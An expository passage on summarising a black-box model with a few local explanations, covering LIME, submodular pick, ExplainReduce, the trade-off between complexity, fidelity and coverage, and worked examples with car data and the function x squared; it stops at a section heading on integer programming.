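# The trade-off between cognitive load and faithful understanding when a few explanations summarise a black-box model

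## Two things users need from a summary of a model

A black-box model is a model whose outputs a person can observe but whose inner workings are unavailable or too complex to follow. Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, describe two ways this happens. A company may sell an image-recognition service that returns labels without giving access to the model. In other cases, the user has every parameter of a large neural network and still cannot interpret them. Organisations use AI systems to score credit and predict whether someone on bail will reoffend, so the people responsible have reason to ask how a model arrives at its predictions. Much of the research on this problem is about explaining predictions one at a time.

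Suppose a black box predicts fuel consumption for the cars in the AutoMPG dataset, which holds a few hundred. It predicts miles per gallon from seven attributes, among them weight, horsepower, number of cylinders, model year and displacement (the volume of the engine). A user who wonders why the model predicted 18 miles per gallon for one car can obtain a short formula for that car, showing which attributes raised the prediction and which lowered it. Repeating this for every car would produce several hundred formulas, too many for the user to read. A model in daily use may produce many thousands of predictions, while its user has time for perhaps five or ten explanations.

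Each such formula is a surrogate, a simple model (such as a short linear formula or a rule) fitted to the black box's outputs rather than to the true answers. If the black box predicts 18 miles per gallon for a car that really does 25, a good surrogate also predicts 18. Fidelity is how closely the explanation's predictions match the black box's outputs, whether or not either is correct.

A local explanation is a simple account of the model's behaviour on one case and cases close to it. A global explanation is a single account for all the model's inputs. For the cars, a global linear formula must give an extra cylinder the same effect on every prediction, but in a complex model that effect can vary from car to car. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Groupwise Explanations for Black-Box Models*, explained a model of this dataset with four formulas, one for each of four groups of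 cars. The number of cylinders affected the predictions for American cars with many cylinders and Japanese cars with small displacement, which together made up 62% of the cars. It hardly affected the predictions for the other 38%, American cars with few cylinders and European cars with low acceleration. A global formula would therefore misdescribe the model on 62% of the cars if it ignored cylinders, and on the rest if it gave them a substantial weight. Each of the four formulas is a groupwise explanation, a single account for a group of cases on which the model behaves alike.

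### How LIME explains one prediction

Gao and colleagues build on LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), a local method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). "Model-agnostic" means that the method works on any model, because it needs only the black box's outputs. For a single car, LIME first generates many altered copies, some heavier, some with less horsepower, some changed in several attributes at once. It runs the black box on every copy to get its predicted mileage. It then fits a short linear formula to these predictions, weighting each copy by how closely it resembles the original car, so that errors on close copies count for more than errors on distant ones.

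In symbols, the explanation of a case $x$ is the surrogate $g$, out of a family $G$ of simple models, that solves

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where $f$ is the black box. The term $\mathcal{L}$ is the surrogate's error in the neighbourhood of $x$:

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z,\,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

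Each altered copy $z$ contributes the squared difference between the black box's output and the surrogate's, multiplied by the weight $\pi_x(z)$, which depends on the distance $D$ between the copy and the original. The weight is 1 for a copy identical to the original, 0.37 at distance $\sigma$, and 0.02 at distance $2\sigma$. The width $\sigma$ therefore sets the size of the neighbourhood the explanation describes, and "close to it" in the definition of a local explanation has no meaning until someone chooses $\sigma$.

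The copy appears twice, as $z$ and as $z'$, because the black box and its human reader may need different descriptions of the same thing. A text classifier may work on long lists of numbers that stand for words, whereas a reader wants to know which words were present. For text, LIME deletes words, runs the black box on the numerical version $z$, and fits the formula to $z'$, a list with a one for each word that remains and a zero for each word deleted. For tabular data such as the cars, Gao and colleagues use the attributes as both $z$ and $z'$.

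The term $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero if the formula uses at most $m$ features and to infinity otherwise, so $m$ is a hard limit on length. Gao and colleagues restate the objective with $\Omega(g)$ multiplied by a factor $\lambda$, and a larger $\lambda$ favours a shorter formula even if its error is larger. Finding the best $m$ features exactly would take too much computation, so LIME selects features with Lasso, a regression technique that pushes most weights to zero, and then computes the weights of the selected features by ordinary least squares. Ribeiro and colleagues took under three seconds on a laptop to explain one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees, using 5,000 altered copies. Explaining one prediction of an image classifier took about ten minutes.

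To check fidelity, Ribeiro and colleagues trained classifiers on book and DVD reviews and limited them to at most ten features per review, so that the right explanation was known in advance. LIME recovered more than 90% of the features that mattered. This test is only possible with simple models, so it provides less evidence about deep networks. A linear formula can also fail locally if the black box is strongly non-linear even within the neighbourhood, although LIME can at least estimate that error on its altered copies and report it. A good local fit also doesn't carry over to the whole model, since a feature that matters near one case may be unimportant elsewhere.

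### The two demands

An example from Ribeiro and colleagues shows why users want more than single explanations. They trained a classifier to tell newsgroup articles about Christianity from articles about atheism, and it labelled 94% of held-out articles correctly. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training articles, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. This one explanation exposed the fault, but a user would have to look at more to find out how many other predictions depended on such words, or whether the model had other faults. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that people will look at only so many explanations. They call this limit the explanation budget, K, and add a step that picks which K cases to show.

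Gao and colleagues name two things users need from a few explanations that summarise a model. The first is a faithful understanding of the model's overall behaviour with limited cognitive load, which is the mental effort needed to read, remember and apply the explanations. The second is the ability to predict accurately what the model will do on cases they have not yet seen.

To understand a model overall, a user could read every local explanation, which would be faithful but take far too long. A single global explanation is quicker to read, but for a complex model it will usually be either inaccurate or too long to be useful. Weld and Bansal regard this conflict between comprehensibility and fidelity as almost unavoidable, because any simplification of a large network leaves out something that affects its output. A set of K explanations is a compromise. Gao and colleagues object that earlier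 methods chose the set by rules of thumb about which explanations are representative, without directly optimising the set's fidelity over all cases.

K is also an incomplete measure of cognitive load. For the cars, Gao and colleagues allowed four explanations of five features each, or 20 weights in all. For a classifier of movie reviews, they allowed 20 explanations of 50 words each, or 1,000 weights. That is probably too many for anyone to hold in mind, even though K is only five times as large. The load depends on K and m together, and on how much effort it takes to work out where each explanation applies.

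Predicting the output on unseen cases is a version of simulatability, which is how well a person can predict a model's output on a given case. Weld and Bansal instead prefer to test whether a person can say how the output would change if a feature changed. They point out that anyone who can predict the output can also predict the effect of a change, but the reverse does not hold. If a linear formula has a weight for each of several thousand words, a reader can look up one word's weight and see what deleting that word would do, but cannot add up the whole formula. Gao and colleagues therefore ask for the harder ability, although in their experiment with people they made it easier for the cars by having participants choose one of only four ranges for the output.

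### The analogy with memory

Gao and colleagues justify pairing these demands by analogy with human memory. They use the limited capacity model that Annie Lang published in the *Journal of Communication* in 2000, which divides information processing into encoding, storage and retrieval. In their analogy, a local method such as LIME helps with encoding because it turns one prediction into a piece of information that a person can take in. Storage corresponds to overall understanding, which requires the user to pick out the important pieces and retain them with limited mental resources. Retrieval corresponds to prediction on unseen cases, for which the user must recall the relevant piece at the right moment.

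Lang's model comes from the study of media messages. *Brand safety* (Bellman, Abdelmoety and colleagues, 2018) applied a later version of it to online video advertising, and gives the three terms specific meanings. Encoding puts the content that a viewer attends to into long-term memory, storage links it with older memories, and retrieval reactivates it. Recognition (has the viewer seen this before?) measures encoding, recall with a cue measures storage, and recall without one measures retrieval. *The Limited Capacity Model of Motivated Mediated Message Processing* (Huskey, Wilcox and colleagues, 2020) pooled 683 effects from 142 articles on the model and found an average correlation of 0.235, with considerable variation between effects. This is reasonable support for the model in its own field, which covers subjects such as health campaigns, news and entertainment.

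It does not show that the model carries over to explanations of a black box, and there are reasons for caution. According to Bellman and colleagues, viewers have little capacity left for storage and retrieval because a video runs at its own speed, whereas a person studying four formulas can slow down or go back. Retrieval in Lang's sense also means reactivating a memory. The user of a summary must instead decide which of several explanations fits a new case, and that remains difficult even with all of them in view.

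Gao and colleagues' experiments do not test the analogy. They hired five native English speakers to study the explanations produced by each of several methods, along with information about when each explanation applied. Each person then matched five unseen cases to explanations and predicted the model's output for each case. The study scored matching and prediction separately, but it included no recognition or recall test and did not vary how much the participants had to remember. Its results bear on whether people can use a set of explanations, but not on whether "storage" and "retrieval" correctly describe what the participants did. The two demands make sense without the analogy.

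### Remembering every explanation and applying the wrong one

A user can satisfy one demand and fail the other. For example, a user who has memorised the four car formulas may see a European car with a large engine, recall the formula for American cars with many cylinders, and expect the number of cylinders to clearly affect the predicted mileage. In the European group, it has almost no effect. The user remembered the formulas correctly, and the one they used was faithful to the cars it came from, but they did not know its region of application, the set of cases for which it is meant.

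Ordinary measurements of fidelity can hide this problem. An analyst who already knows the black box's prediction for a car can try all four formulas and keep the one that comes closest. If the black box predicted 21 miles per gallon, one formula gives 30 and another gives 20, the analyst keeps the formula that gives 20 and records a small error. A user who has to predict the output cannot choose this way, because they do not yet know the 21. Gao and colleagues make the same objection to any scheme that needs the model's output on a new case before it can assign an explanation to that case.

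The opposite failure is also possible. Nobody would misapply the region "all American cars", but a single formula for it would merge cars for which cylinders matter with cars for which they do not, so users would predict badly even though they always picked the right explanation.

Both kinds of mismatch appear in the user study. Five people each judged five cases, giving 25 answers per method and dataset. With Gao and colleagues' own method, they matched 92% of the movie reviews to the correct explanation and predicted the model's label for 84%, or 23 and 21 answers, so at least two correct matches led to a wrong prediction. With MAPLE, an earlier local method, they matched 72% and predicted 76%, so at least one correct prediction followed a wrong match. A review has only two possible labels, so someone who chose the wrong explanation will often predict the right label by chance. Each answer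 counts for 4 percentage points, so the results are too coarse to rank methods closely, but they show that matching and prediction need separate scores.

Raising K does not remove the difficulty. A fifth car formula might fit some cars better than any of the four, but users would have to learn it and could confuse it with the others. The problem is to find one short set of explanations that gives a faithful picture of the whole model and also leads a person to the right explanation for a new case.

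## How complexity, fidelity and coverage limit one another

An explanation can be both short and accurate if it only has to describe part of a model's behaviour, just as a straight line fits a short stretch of a curve better than the whole curve. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) uses this idea to relate a surrogate's complexity, its fidelity to the black box, and its coverage, which here means how much of the input space it is supposed to describe. Improving one usually worsens at least one of the others.

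### Narrowing the region

Poyiadzi and colleagues begin with global surrogates. On a toy problem, they fitted decision trees (flowcharts of yes-or-no questions about the features) to a black box's outputs, then counted how often each tree gave the same label as the black box on a fine grid of points. A tree five questions deep, with seven end points, agreed with the black box on 92% of the points.

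For a given region of the input space, the Pareto frontier is the set of surrogates for which no simpler surrogate is at least as faithful. Along the frontier, greater fidelity requires more complexity. A smaller region has its own frontier, which Poyiadzi and colleagues argue is more favourable. If a tree matches the black box on 92% of points across the whole input space, a tree of the same size could match it on at least 92% of points in part of that space, or a smaller tree could reach 92% there.

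Whether narrowing the region a surrogate covers can reduce fidelity depends on how the analyst measures fidelity. If the measure is the largest error anywhere in the region, narrowing can never hurt, because the analyst can keep the old surrogate, and its largest error on part of the region cannot exceed its largest error on the whole. If the measure is an average, narrowing can hurt. Suppose a black box outputs 0 on 90% of the range and flips rapidly between 0 and 1 on the remaining tenth. A surrogate that always predicts 0 is right about 95% of the time overall, but only about half the time on that tenth, and no short rule would do much better there. Narrowing helps if it leaves out behaviour that the surrogate cannot reproduce. With a smooth black box, it usually helps eventually, since a small enough piece of a smooth curve is nearly straight.

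A region can also be too narrow. If it lies entirely on one side of a classifier's decision boundary, every case in it gets the same label. A surrogate that always predicts this label has perfect fidelity, but the user can't learn from it what would change the prediction. Poyiadzi and colleagues therefore treat coverage as a third objective. Given two surrogates with the same complexity and accuracy, they prefer the one with the larger region because it is more general.

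They describe three ways of posing the problem, depending on what the analyst needs to hold fixed:

- An analyst who must account for a given set of cases fixes the coverage, limits the complexity to m non-zero coefficients, and looks for the most accurate linear model within those limits.
- An analyst who needs a minimum accuracy fixes that, and studies how much complexity each level of coverage requires.
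- An analyst whose readers can handle only m coefficients fixes the complexity, and studies how accuracy falls as coverage grows.

Many methods fix both coverage and complexity. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) defines an explanation as a model of limited complexity that approximates the black box with high fidelity on a chosen region. Similarly, an analyst using LIME sets the number of features m and the neighbourhood width σ, and then has to accept the resulting error.

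### The half-moons and diabetes experiments

To illustrate the trade-off, Poyiadzi and colleagues trained a neural network on half-moons, a synthetic dataset with two features in which each class forms a crescent that hooks into the other. They chose one point to explain and drew four circles of different sizes around it. In each circle they sampled 2,000 points uniformly at random, labelled them with the network, and fitted a logistic regression as the surrogate, which separates the two classes with a straight line. Every surrogate had two coefficients, so complexity stayed constant while the radius of the circle set the coverage.

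As the circle shrank, the surrogate reproduced more of the network's labels, though its accuracy was almost the same in the two smallest circles. The sign of the first feature's coefficient also changed. It was positive in the largest circle, so raising the feature appeared to push the network towards one class, but it was negative in the smaller circles. Each sign comes from the best straight line for its circle, but users shown different explanations without the radius could draw opposite conclusions about the same prediction.

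An unlucky sample could have caused that reversal, so Poyiadzi and colleagues also fitted 500 surrogates at each of many radii, each to a new sample of 200 points from the neighbourhood. As the radius grew, accuracy generally fell, the surrogates varied slightly more between samples, and one coefficient still changed from negative to positive. On another synthetic dataset, they used decision trees with no size limit, which kept good fidelity at every radius and became simpler as the radius shrank.

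The diabetes experiment varied all three quantities. Poyiadzi and colleagues split the dataset's numerical target at the median to make two classes. They then fitted logistic regressions with a Lasso penalty, relaxing it step by step so that more features could enter the formula, and repeated this for several radii. With a smaller radius, accuracy was generally higher along the whole sequence of models, and the sequence started with fewer non-zero coefficients.

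These small demonstrations use what Poyiadzi and colleagues call toy datasets and involve no human participants, and most results appear only as plots. They illustrate the trade-off but do not show how large it is for models in use. Because points are sampled uniformly, fidelity partly reflects points that no real case resembles. The radius of a sphere is also a poor guide to the number of cases inside it. Halving the radius leaves a quarter of the area with two features, but less than a thousandth of the volume with ten. Poyiadzi and colleagues acknowledge that a sphere is a generic choice and that problems with many features would need larger samples.

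They propose letting users vary the radius and watch how the accuracy and coefficients change. This would show where an explanation stops holding, which a fixed radius hides. But users would have to examine many surrogates for a single case, and a user limited to K explanations for the whole model can't do that often.

### A worked example with straight lines

The following example does not come from any of these studies. Suppose the black box computes $x^2$ for a single input $x$ drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1. The summary divides this range into K equal intervals and gives the best-fitting straight line for each.

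On an interval of width $w$ centred on $c$, the black box's output is

$$x^2 = c^2 + 2c(x-c) + (x-c)^2$$

The first two terms already form a straight line, so all the error comes from the last term. The best a line can do with it is to add its average, $w^2/12$. The mean squared error that remains is $w^4/80 - w^4/144 = w^4/180$. With $w = 1/K$, the root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) is

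$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{K^2\sqrt{180}}$$

To use the summary, a person must hold two numbers for each line plus the K−1 boundaries between intervals, or 3K−1 numbers in all.

| Lines (K) | Numbers to hold | Error in the output | Error in the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.0745 | 0.577 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.0186 | 0.289 |
| 4 | 11 | 0.0047 | 0.144 |
| 8 | 23 | 0.0012 | 0.072 |

Going from one line to two adds three numbers and reduces the error by 0.056. Going from two to four adds six more and reduces it by only 0.014. Each added number therefore reduces the error by an eighth as much as before, and this reduction shrinks by the same factor at the next doubling. The error still falls by a factor of four with each doubling, so the extra lines are worthwhile for someone who needs high precision. But a person who rounds predictions to one decimal place would gain little from more than two lines,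 and each new boundary adds another chance to pick the wrong line.

Reducing coverage is another way to lower the error. A single line fitted to half the range also has an error of 0.0186, the same as two lines over the whole range, but its coverage is 50%. It needs two numbers for the line and a third to say where it stops, compared with five. More generally, if K equal intervals cover only a share $C$ of the range, each has width $C/K$ and the error is

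$$\text{error} = \frac{(C/K)^2}{\sqrt{180}}$$

This equation describes the trade-off in the example. At full coverage, the error falls only if K, the number of lines, rises. Doubling the coverage from 50% to 100% while keeping the error at 0.0186 requires a second line. With only one line, the same doubling multiplies the error by four.

The last column of the table matters to users who want to know how the output would change if the input changed, which is Weld and Bansal's preferred test of understanding. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) measures the gap between a model and its surrogate as the squared difference between their gradients (the rates at which the output changes with each input). It also warns that a model's explanations can differ from those of a simplified surrogate by an arbitrarily large amount. For $x^2$, the root-mean-square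 error in the slope is $1/(K\sqrt{3})$, so doubling the number of lines only halves it. A summary can predict outputs well but describe only roughly how they change with the inputs.

Real models are harder to summarise than this. The curve $x^2$ bends equally everywhere, so equal intervals work best, but a black box may be flat in one place and change sharply in another. The number of features matters even more. If a model curves in all seven attributes of the cars, halving the interval on every attribute would take 128 formulas, compared with two for a single attribute. A summary of four formulas can approximate the model well only if its behaviour changes mainly along a few directions.

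Fidelity also depends on how complex the black box is. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) measured local fidelity on five datasets as the black box became more complex. Linear surrogates lost fidelity fastest. The fidelity of ordinary decision trees levelled off or fell once the network had two or three layers. The paper's proposed surrogate, a neural decision tree, stayed much more faithful, although the method's own developers ran the test. A more flexible surrogate can also be harder to read. In the $x^2$ example, a single formula with a squared term would have no error, but only a reader who understands squaring could use it.

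### Five meanings of coverage

Poyiadzi and colleagues represent coverage by a radius. Other work on summaries usually reports a number or a percentage, but the word has several meanings:

- When Ribeiro and colleagues select K cases to show a user, coverage is the total importance of the features that appear in at least one of the selected explanations.
- For Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025), in *ExplainReduce*, it is the share of cases that at least one explanation fits within a set error tolerance.
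- *Optimal Local Explainer Aggregation for Interpretable Prediction* (2020) gives each explanation a radius and counts the cases that fall inside at least one of them.
- In work on rules, coverage is the number or share of cases that satisfy the conditions of at least one rule.
- A method such as *Learning Groupwise Explanations for Black-Box Models*, which calculates the probability that a case belongs to each group, also allows an analyst to count only the cases assigned with enough confidence.

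Hybrid models, in which an interpretable model handles some cases and a black box handles the rest, have a related measure. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) calls the share of cases the interpretable model handles "transparency". The interpretable model makes the predictions for those cases itself, so fidelity to a black box doesn't apply.

Coverage percentages based on different definitions are not comparable, and even a single definition can give very different results. The table shows the coverage of two lines from the $x^2$ example, $x - 1/6$, fitted to the whole range, and $x/2 - 1/24$, fitted to the lower half. Every figure is a share of the whole range from 0 to 1.

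| What counts as covered | Line fitted to the whole range | Line fitted to the lower half |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in the interval used for fitting | 100% | 50% |
| Cases with an error of at most 0.10 | 86% | 60% |
| Cases with an error of at most 0.05 | 37% | 52% |
| Cases with an error of at most 0.02 | 14% | 35% |

The first line's coverage ranges from 14% to 100% depending on the tolerance, although the line itself stays the same. It covers more than the second line at a tolerance of 0.10 but less at 0.05. A summary with a reported coverage of 86% is therefore not necessarily better than one with 52%.

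Other choices also affect the coverage figure. A tolerance of 0.05 is not equally strict for a predicted probability and for miles per gallon, and the cases that fall within a given radius depend on how the analyst scales the features. A rule can apply to 90% of cases and predict the black box badly on many of them, so its coverage has to be read alongside its fidelity. Seppäläinen and colleagues count a case as covered if any explanation in the set fits it, whether or not a user would know to choose that one. Their method can also select explanations to maximise coverage, which gives it an advantage on this measure over methods with a different objective.

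Research on evaluating explanations has paid little attention to coverage. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 362 publications that propose ways to evaluate explanations automatically, and sorted them into 41 groups of measures. Eighteen groups directly address fidelity, and only two address coverage. The first is the share of inputs for which a method gives a valid explanation, where the meaning of "valid" depends on the method. For LIME, it can mean that enough of the altered copies of an input fall into the relevant classes to fit a reliable local formula. The second is the share of output classes that appear in the explanation, so a set of rules that omits a class would score below 100%.

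Dembinsky and colleagues define coverage as having an explanation for every case, and regard it as less essential than fidelity. That is reasonable for a method that produces a new explanation for each prediction, but too lenient for a summary limited to K explanations. A single global formula would score 100% because it provides an explanation for every case, however badly it fits. The user needs to know how many cases have no explanation that fits well.

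*Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models that adapt to context, comes closer to meeting this need. For combinations of several local surrogates, it recommends reporting how the neighbourhoods are defined, the "fraction of test cases with acceptable local fit", and where the local and global surrogates disagree. This definition of coverage takes fit into account. It also uses test cases, which matters because users will apply the summary to cases it was not built from. However, the survey does not define acceptable fit, and its checklist for reporting explanations has no entry for coverage.

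Yao and colleagues suggest a local version of R² as one measure of fit. It is the share of the variation in the black box's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. In the $x^2$ example, R² is 0.94 both for the line fitted to the whole range and for the line fitted to the lower half, measured on that half, even though the second line's error is only a quarter as large. The outputs vary less in the lower half, so the smaller error is the same fraction of the variation. An analyst who judged fit by R² alone would conclude that narrowing the region had not improved it. Reporting coverage at several error tolerances, expressed in the units of the output, would show the improvement.

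## Selecting a few explanations from many

A simple way to build a short summary is to generate a local explanation for each of many cases and keep K of them. This method doesn't change the explanations, so the summary depends on which ones it keeps. Checking every combination is rarely practical, since there are about 255 billion ways to choose five explanations from 500. A selection method therefore needs a score for how good a set is and a quick way to find a high-scoring set.

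### Submodular pick

Ribeiro and colleagues call their selection method submodular pick. It starts from LIME's local explanations and looks for K of them that together show the user as many important features as possible, with little repetition.

The method first arranges the explanations in a matrix $W$, with a row for each case and a column for each feature. The entry $W_{ij}$ is the absolute value of the weight that feature $j$ has in the explanation of case $i$, or zero if the explanation leaves that feature out. Each feature then gets an importance score, the square root of its column total:

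$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_{i} W_{ij}}$$

Each word's score is the square root of the sum of its weights, so a word whose weights add up to 100 scores 10 and one whose weights add up to 4 scores 2. This reduces a 25-fold difference to a fivefold one, which stops a few very common words from dominating the selection.

The coverage of a set of explanations $V$ adds up the importance of the features it shows:

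$$c(V) = \sum_{j} \mathbb{1}\bigl[\text{some } i \in V \text{ has } W_{ij} > 0\bigr]\; I_j$$

A feature counts in full the first time it appears in a selected explanation and adds nothing after that. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate this with five documents and five words. Once the method has picked the second document, the third adds nothing, because its explanation contains only words the user has already seen. The fifth introduces new words, and the explanations for the second and fifth documents together show four of the five words.

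Finding the set with the highest coverage is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large instance in a reasonable time. Submodular pick instead uses a greedy algorithm, which starts with the explanation that has the highest coverage and repeatedly adds the one that increases coverage most, until it has K explanations. Choosing five explanations from 500 this way takes 2,490 comparisons.

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested the method with simulated users. They added ten artificial features to datasets of book and DVD reviews. In the training and validation data, each of these features appeared in 10% of the examples of one class and 20% of the other, so a classifier could learn to rely on it. In the test data, it appeared equally often in both classes and so did not help prediction. They then trained pairs of random forests whose validation accuracies were within 0.1% but whose test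 accuracies differed by at least 5%. The simulated user saw K explanations from each forest, distrusted any artificial feature that appeared in them, and chose the forest with fewer predictions that depended on those features.

Over 800 runs, LIME with submodular pick identified the better forest most often. Its lead over LIME with randomly chosen cases was largest when the user saw only a few explanations. This test suits submodular pick because the simulated user can distrust only features that appear in the selected explanations, and the method is designed to show as many important features as it can.

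The test with people used the newsgroup articles on Christianity and atheism. Participants chose between two classifiers, one trained on the original articles and the other on a version from which Ribeiro and colleagues had removed many features that would not generalise. To find out which classifier worked better, the researchers collected 819 web pages on each subject from other sources.

| Classifier | Accuracy on the original test set | Accuracy on the new web pages |
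|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original articles | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on the cleaned articles | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone who relied on the original test set would choose the wrong classifier. The participants came from the online task marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk and knew something about religion but were not experts in machine learning. Each saw up to six documents, with explanations of up to six words from both classifiers side by side, and said which classifier would do better in the real world. One hundred people took part in each of four conditions, which combined two ways of explaining a prediction with two ways of picking the documents. The explanations came from either LIME or a simpler method that deletes the most influential words until the prediction changes.

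Participants were good at identifying the better classifier in all four conditions. They did much better with documents chosen by submodular pick than with random ones, and better with LIME than with the simpler method under either way of picking. They did best with LIME and submodular pick together.

In another experiment, people with no machine learning background tried to repair the worse classifier. They saw ten explanations of ten words each and marked the words that a classifier should ignore. Ribeiro and colleagues retrained the classifier without those words, showed new explanations to new participants, and repeated this for three rounds. With submodular pick, participants removed an average of 200 words, compared with 157 with random picks, and the classifiers improved more. Each participant spent about 3.6 minutes per round.

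These experiments show that a few well-chosen explanations can help people find faults and compare models. None of the participants had to predict a model's output on a new case, so the results provide little evidence about whether the explanations gave them a faithful understanding of the model.

### What feature coverage leaves out

Gao and colleagues criticise submodular pick, among other methods, for not directly optimising fidelity. It treats a set of explanations as representative if the set shows the important features, and its coverage formula contains no term for error. If two explanations contain the same words, the method scores them equally, even if one reproduces the black box on hundreds of cases and the other only on the case it explains.

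The absolute values in the matrix cause a related problem. Suppose one explanation gives the number of cylinders a strong negative weight and another gives it a weak positive one. Once the method picks either explanation, it marks cylinders as shown, and they no longer count towards picking the other. A user would then see only one of the two ways the model treats cylinders.

The problem is worst for data with few features. The cars have seven attributes and each explanation uses five, so two explanations can cover every attribute. Once two do, the others add no coverage, and the method has no basis for choosing the third and fourth. Ribeiro and colleagues designed the importance score for text, which has thousands of words to cover, and left images to future work.

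Gao and colleagues also used submodular pick in their experiments, to choose explanations from LIME and from MAPLE. With four explanations of the car model, the root-mean-square error on unseen cars was 0.415 with LIME and 0.175 with MAPLE. On a wine-quality dataset, the errors were almost equal (0.372 and 0.371). Both methods used the same selection rule, so the large difference for the cars must come from the explanations or from how the study matched them to new cases, which it did differently for the two methods. Either way, covering the important features was not enough to produce a low error.

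### Selecting by error

Seppäläinen and colleagues observe that local explanations are often interchangeable. If a black box behaves smoothly, the explanation of one case usually fits neighbouring cases almost as well as their own explanations do. Most of a large collection is then redundant, and a few explanations might replace it. Their method, ExplainReduce (published in 2025 and later revised), looks for those few by measuring how well every explanation fits every case.

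The method records the results in a loss matrix $L$, with a row for each explanation and a column for each case. $L_{ij}$ is the error of explanation $i$ on case $j$, compared with the black box's output. This is the squared error for numerical predictions and, for classifiers, the squared Hellinger distance, which measures how far apart two sets of class probabilities are. Because the method needs only predictions, it can select among linear formulas, rules or any other explanations that produce an output for a new case.

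Seppäläinen and colleagues propose three objectives for choosing a set $S$ of K explanations. The first maximises coverage, the share of the $n$ cases that at least one selected explanation fits within a tolerance $\varepsilon$:

$$C(S) = \frac{1}{n}\,\Bigl|\bigl\{\,j : \min_{i \in S} L_{ij} \le \varepsilon\,\bigr\}\Bigr|$$

The minimum-loss objective has no tolerance. It minimises the average error when each case uses its best-fitting explanation:

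$$E(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} \min_{i \in S} L_{ij}$$

The balanced objective combines coverage with the proportional reduction in error from a starting value $E_0$:

$$U(S) = \lambda\, C(S) + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{E_0 - E(S)}{E_0}$$

The weight $\lambda$ is 0.5 unless the analyst changes it.

An invented example shows how the objectives differ. Three formulas predict a black box's output for four cars. For simplicity, errors are absolute differences in miles per gallon, and the tolerance is 1.

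| Formula | Car 1 | Car 2 | Car 3 | Car 4 | Average error | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 3.0 | 75% |
| Q | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0% |
| R | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 4.5 | 25% |

If only one formula is allowed, maximum coverage selects P, which fits three cars well and the fourth very badly. Minimum loss selects Q, which is never far off but misses the tolerance on every car. If $E_0$ is 9, the balanced objective also selects P, which scores 0.71 to Q's 0.39. If two formulas are allowed, P and R are the best set on all three objectives. Together they fit every car within the tolerance and have an average error of 0.75.

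By default, Seppäläinen and colleagues set the tolerance at the 30th percentile of the black box's own errors on the training data. A case therefore counts as covered only if an explanation is at least as close to the black box as the black box is to the truth on its easier cases. The error of the selected sets changed little when they moved the tolerance between the 10th and 50th percentiles or varied $\lambda$.

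### What the greedy guarantee promises

ExplainReduce uses the same greedy algorithm as submodular pick, with a different score. A greedy algorithm never reverses a choice, so it can miss the best set. Suppose explanation A covers cases 1, 2, 3 and 4, B covers cases 1, 2 and 5, and C covers cases 3, 4 and 6. With K = 2, the algorithm takes A first because it covers the most cases. Adding B or C then covers one more case, for a total of five, whereas B and C together cover all six.

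The loss is limited because coverage is submodular, which means that an explanation never adds more coverage to a set than to a smaller set contained in it. For example, C covers three cases on its own but adds only one after A, because A already covers cases 3 and 4. Coverage also never falls when the set grows.

These two properties lead to a guarantee that Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978. Suppose the best set of K explanations covers $M$ cases. At the start, at least one explanation in that set must cover $M/K$ cases or more, since otherwise the K of them could not reach $M$. The greedy choice is at least as good. The same reasoning applies at every later step. Adding the whole best set would close the remaining gap to $M$, so at least one of its members would close $1/K$ of it, and the greedy choice again does at least as well. After K steps, the remaining gap is at most $(1-1/K)^K$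 of $M$, and the greedy set covers at least

$$\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right)^{K}\right) M \;\ge\; \left(1 - \frac{1}{e}\right) M \approx 0.63\,M$$

In the example, $M$ is 6 and $K$ is 2, so the greedy set must cover at least 75% of six cases. That is 4.5, which rounds up to five, and the greedy set covered five. The guarantee is 67% for $K = 5$ and approaches 63% as $K$ grows.

The guarantee for greedy selection compares the chosen set with the best subset of the available explanations, which may itself be poor. If the best two explanations in a collection cover six cases out of 100, a greedy set that covers five satisfies the guarantee but is still a poor summary of the model. For submodular pick, the guarantee applies to the importance of the features shown, not to fidelity, and it does not extend to cases outside the matrix.

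For the minimum-loss objective, the guarantee covers the reduction in error from the starting value $E_0$, not the error itself. In the car example, the greedy algorithm takes Q first because it has the lowest average error, then adds P, for an average error of 1.25. With $E_0 = 9$, this is 94% of the best possible reduction, but the error is two-thirds higher than the 0.75 of P and R. The guarantee for K = 2 allows an average error of up to 2.8, which is worse than Q alone. A higher $E_0$ would weaken the guarantee further. But $E_0$ cannot be set too low, because the reduction may not be submodular if some explanations have errors above it.

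In practice, the greedy algorithm usually does much better than its worst-case guarantee. Seppäläinen and colleagues compared it with the exact optimum on four datasets, choosing five explanations from 100 produced by LIME, which gives about 75 million possible sets. When maximising coverage, the greedy sets reached 97% to 99% of the best possible coverage on average. When minimising loss, their error averaged 1.25 to 2.1 times that of the exact optimum on the cases used for selection, but at most 1.2 times on unseen cases. The exact optimum is only optimal for the cases used to find it, so a more thorough search brings little benefit on new ones.

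### Exact selection by integer programming

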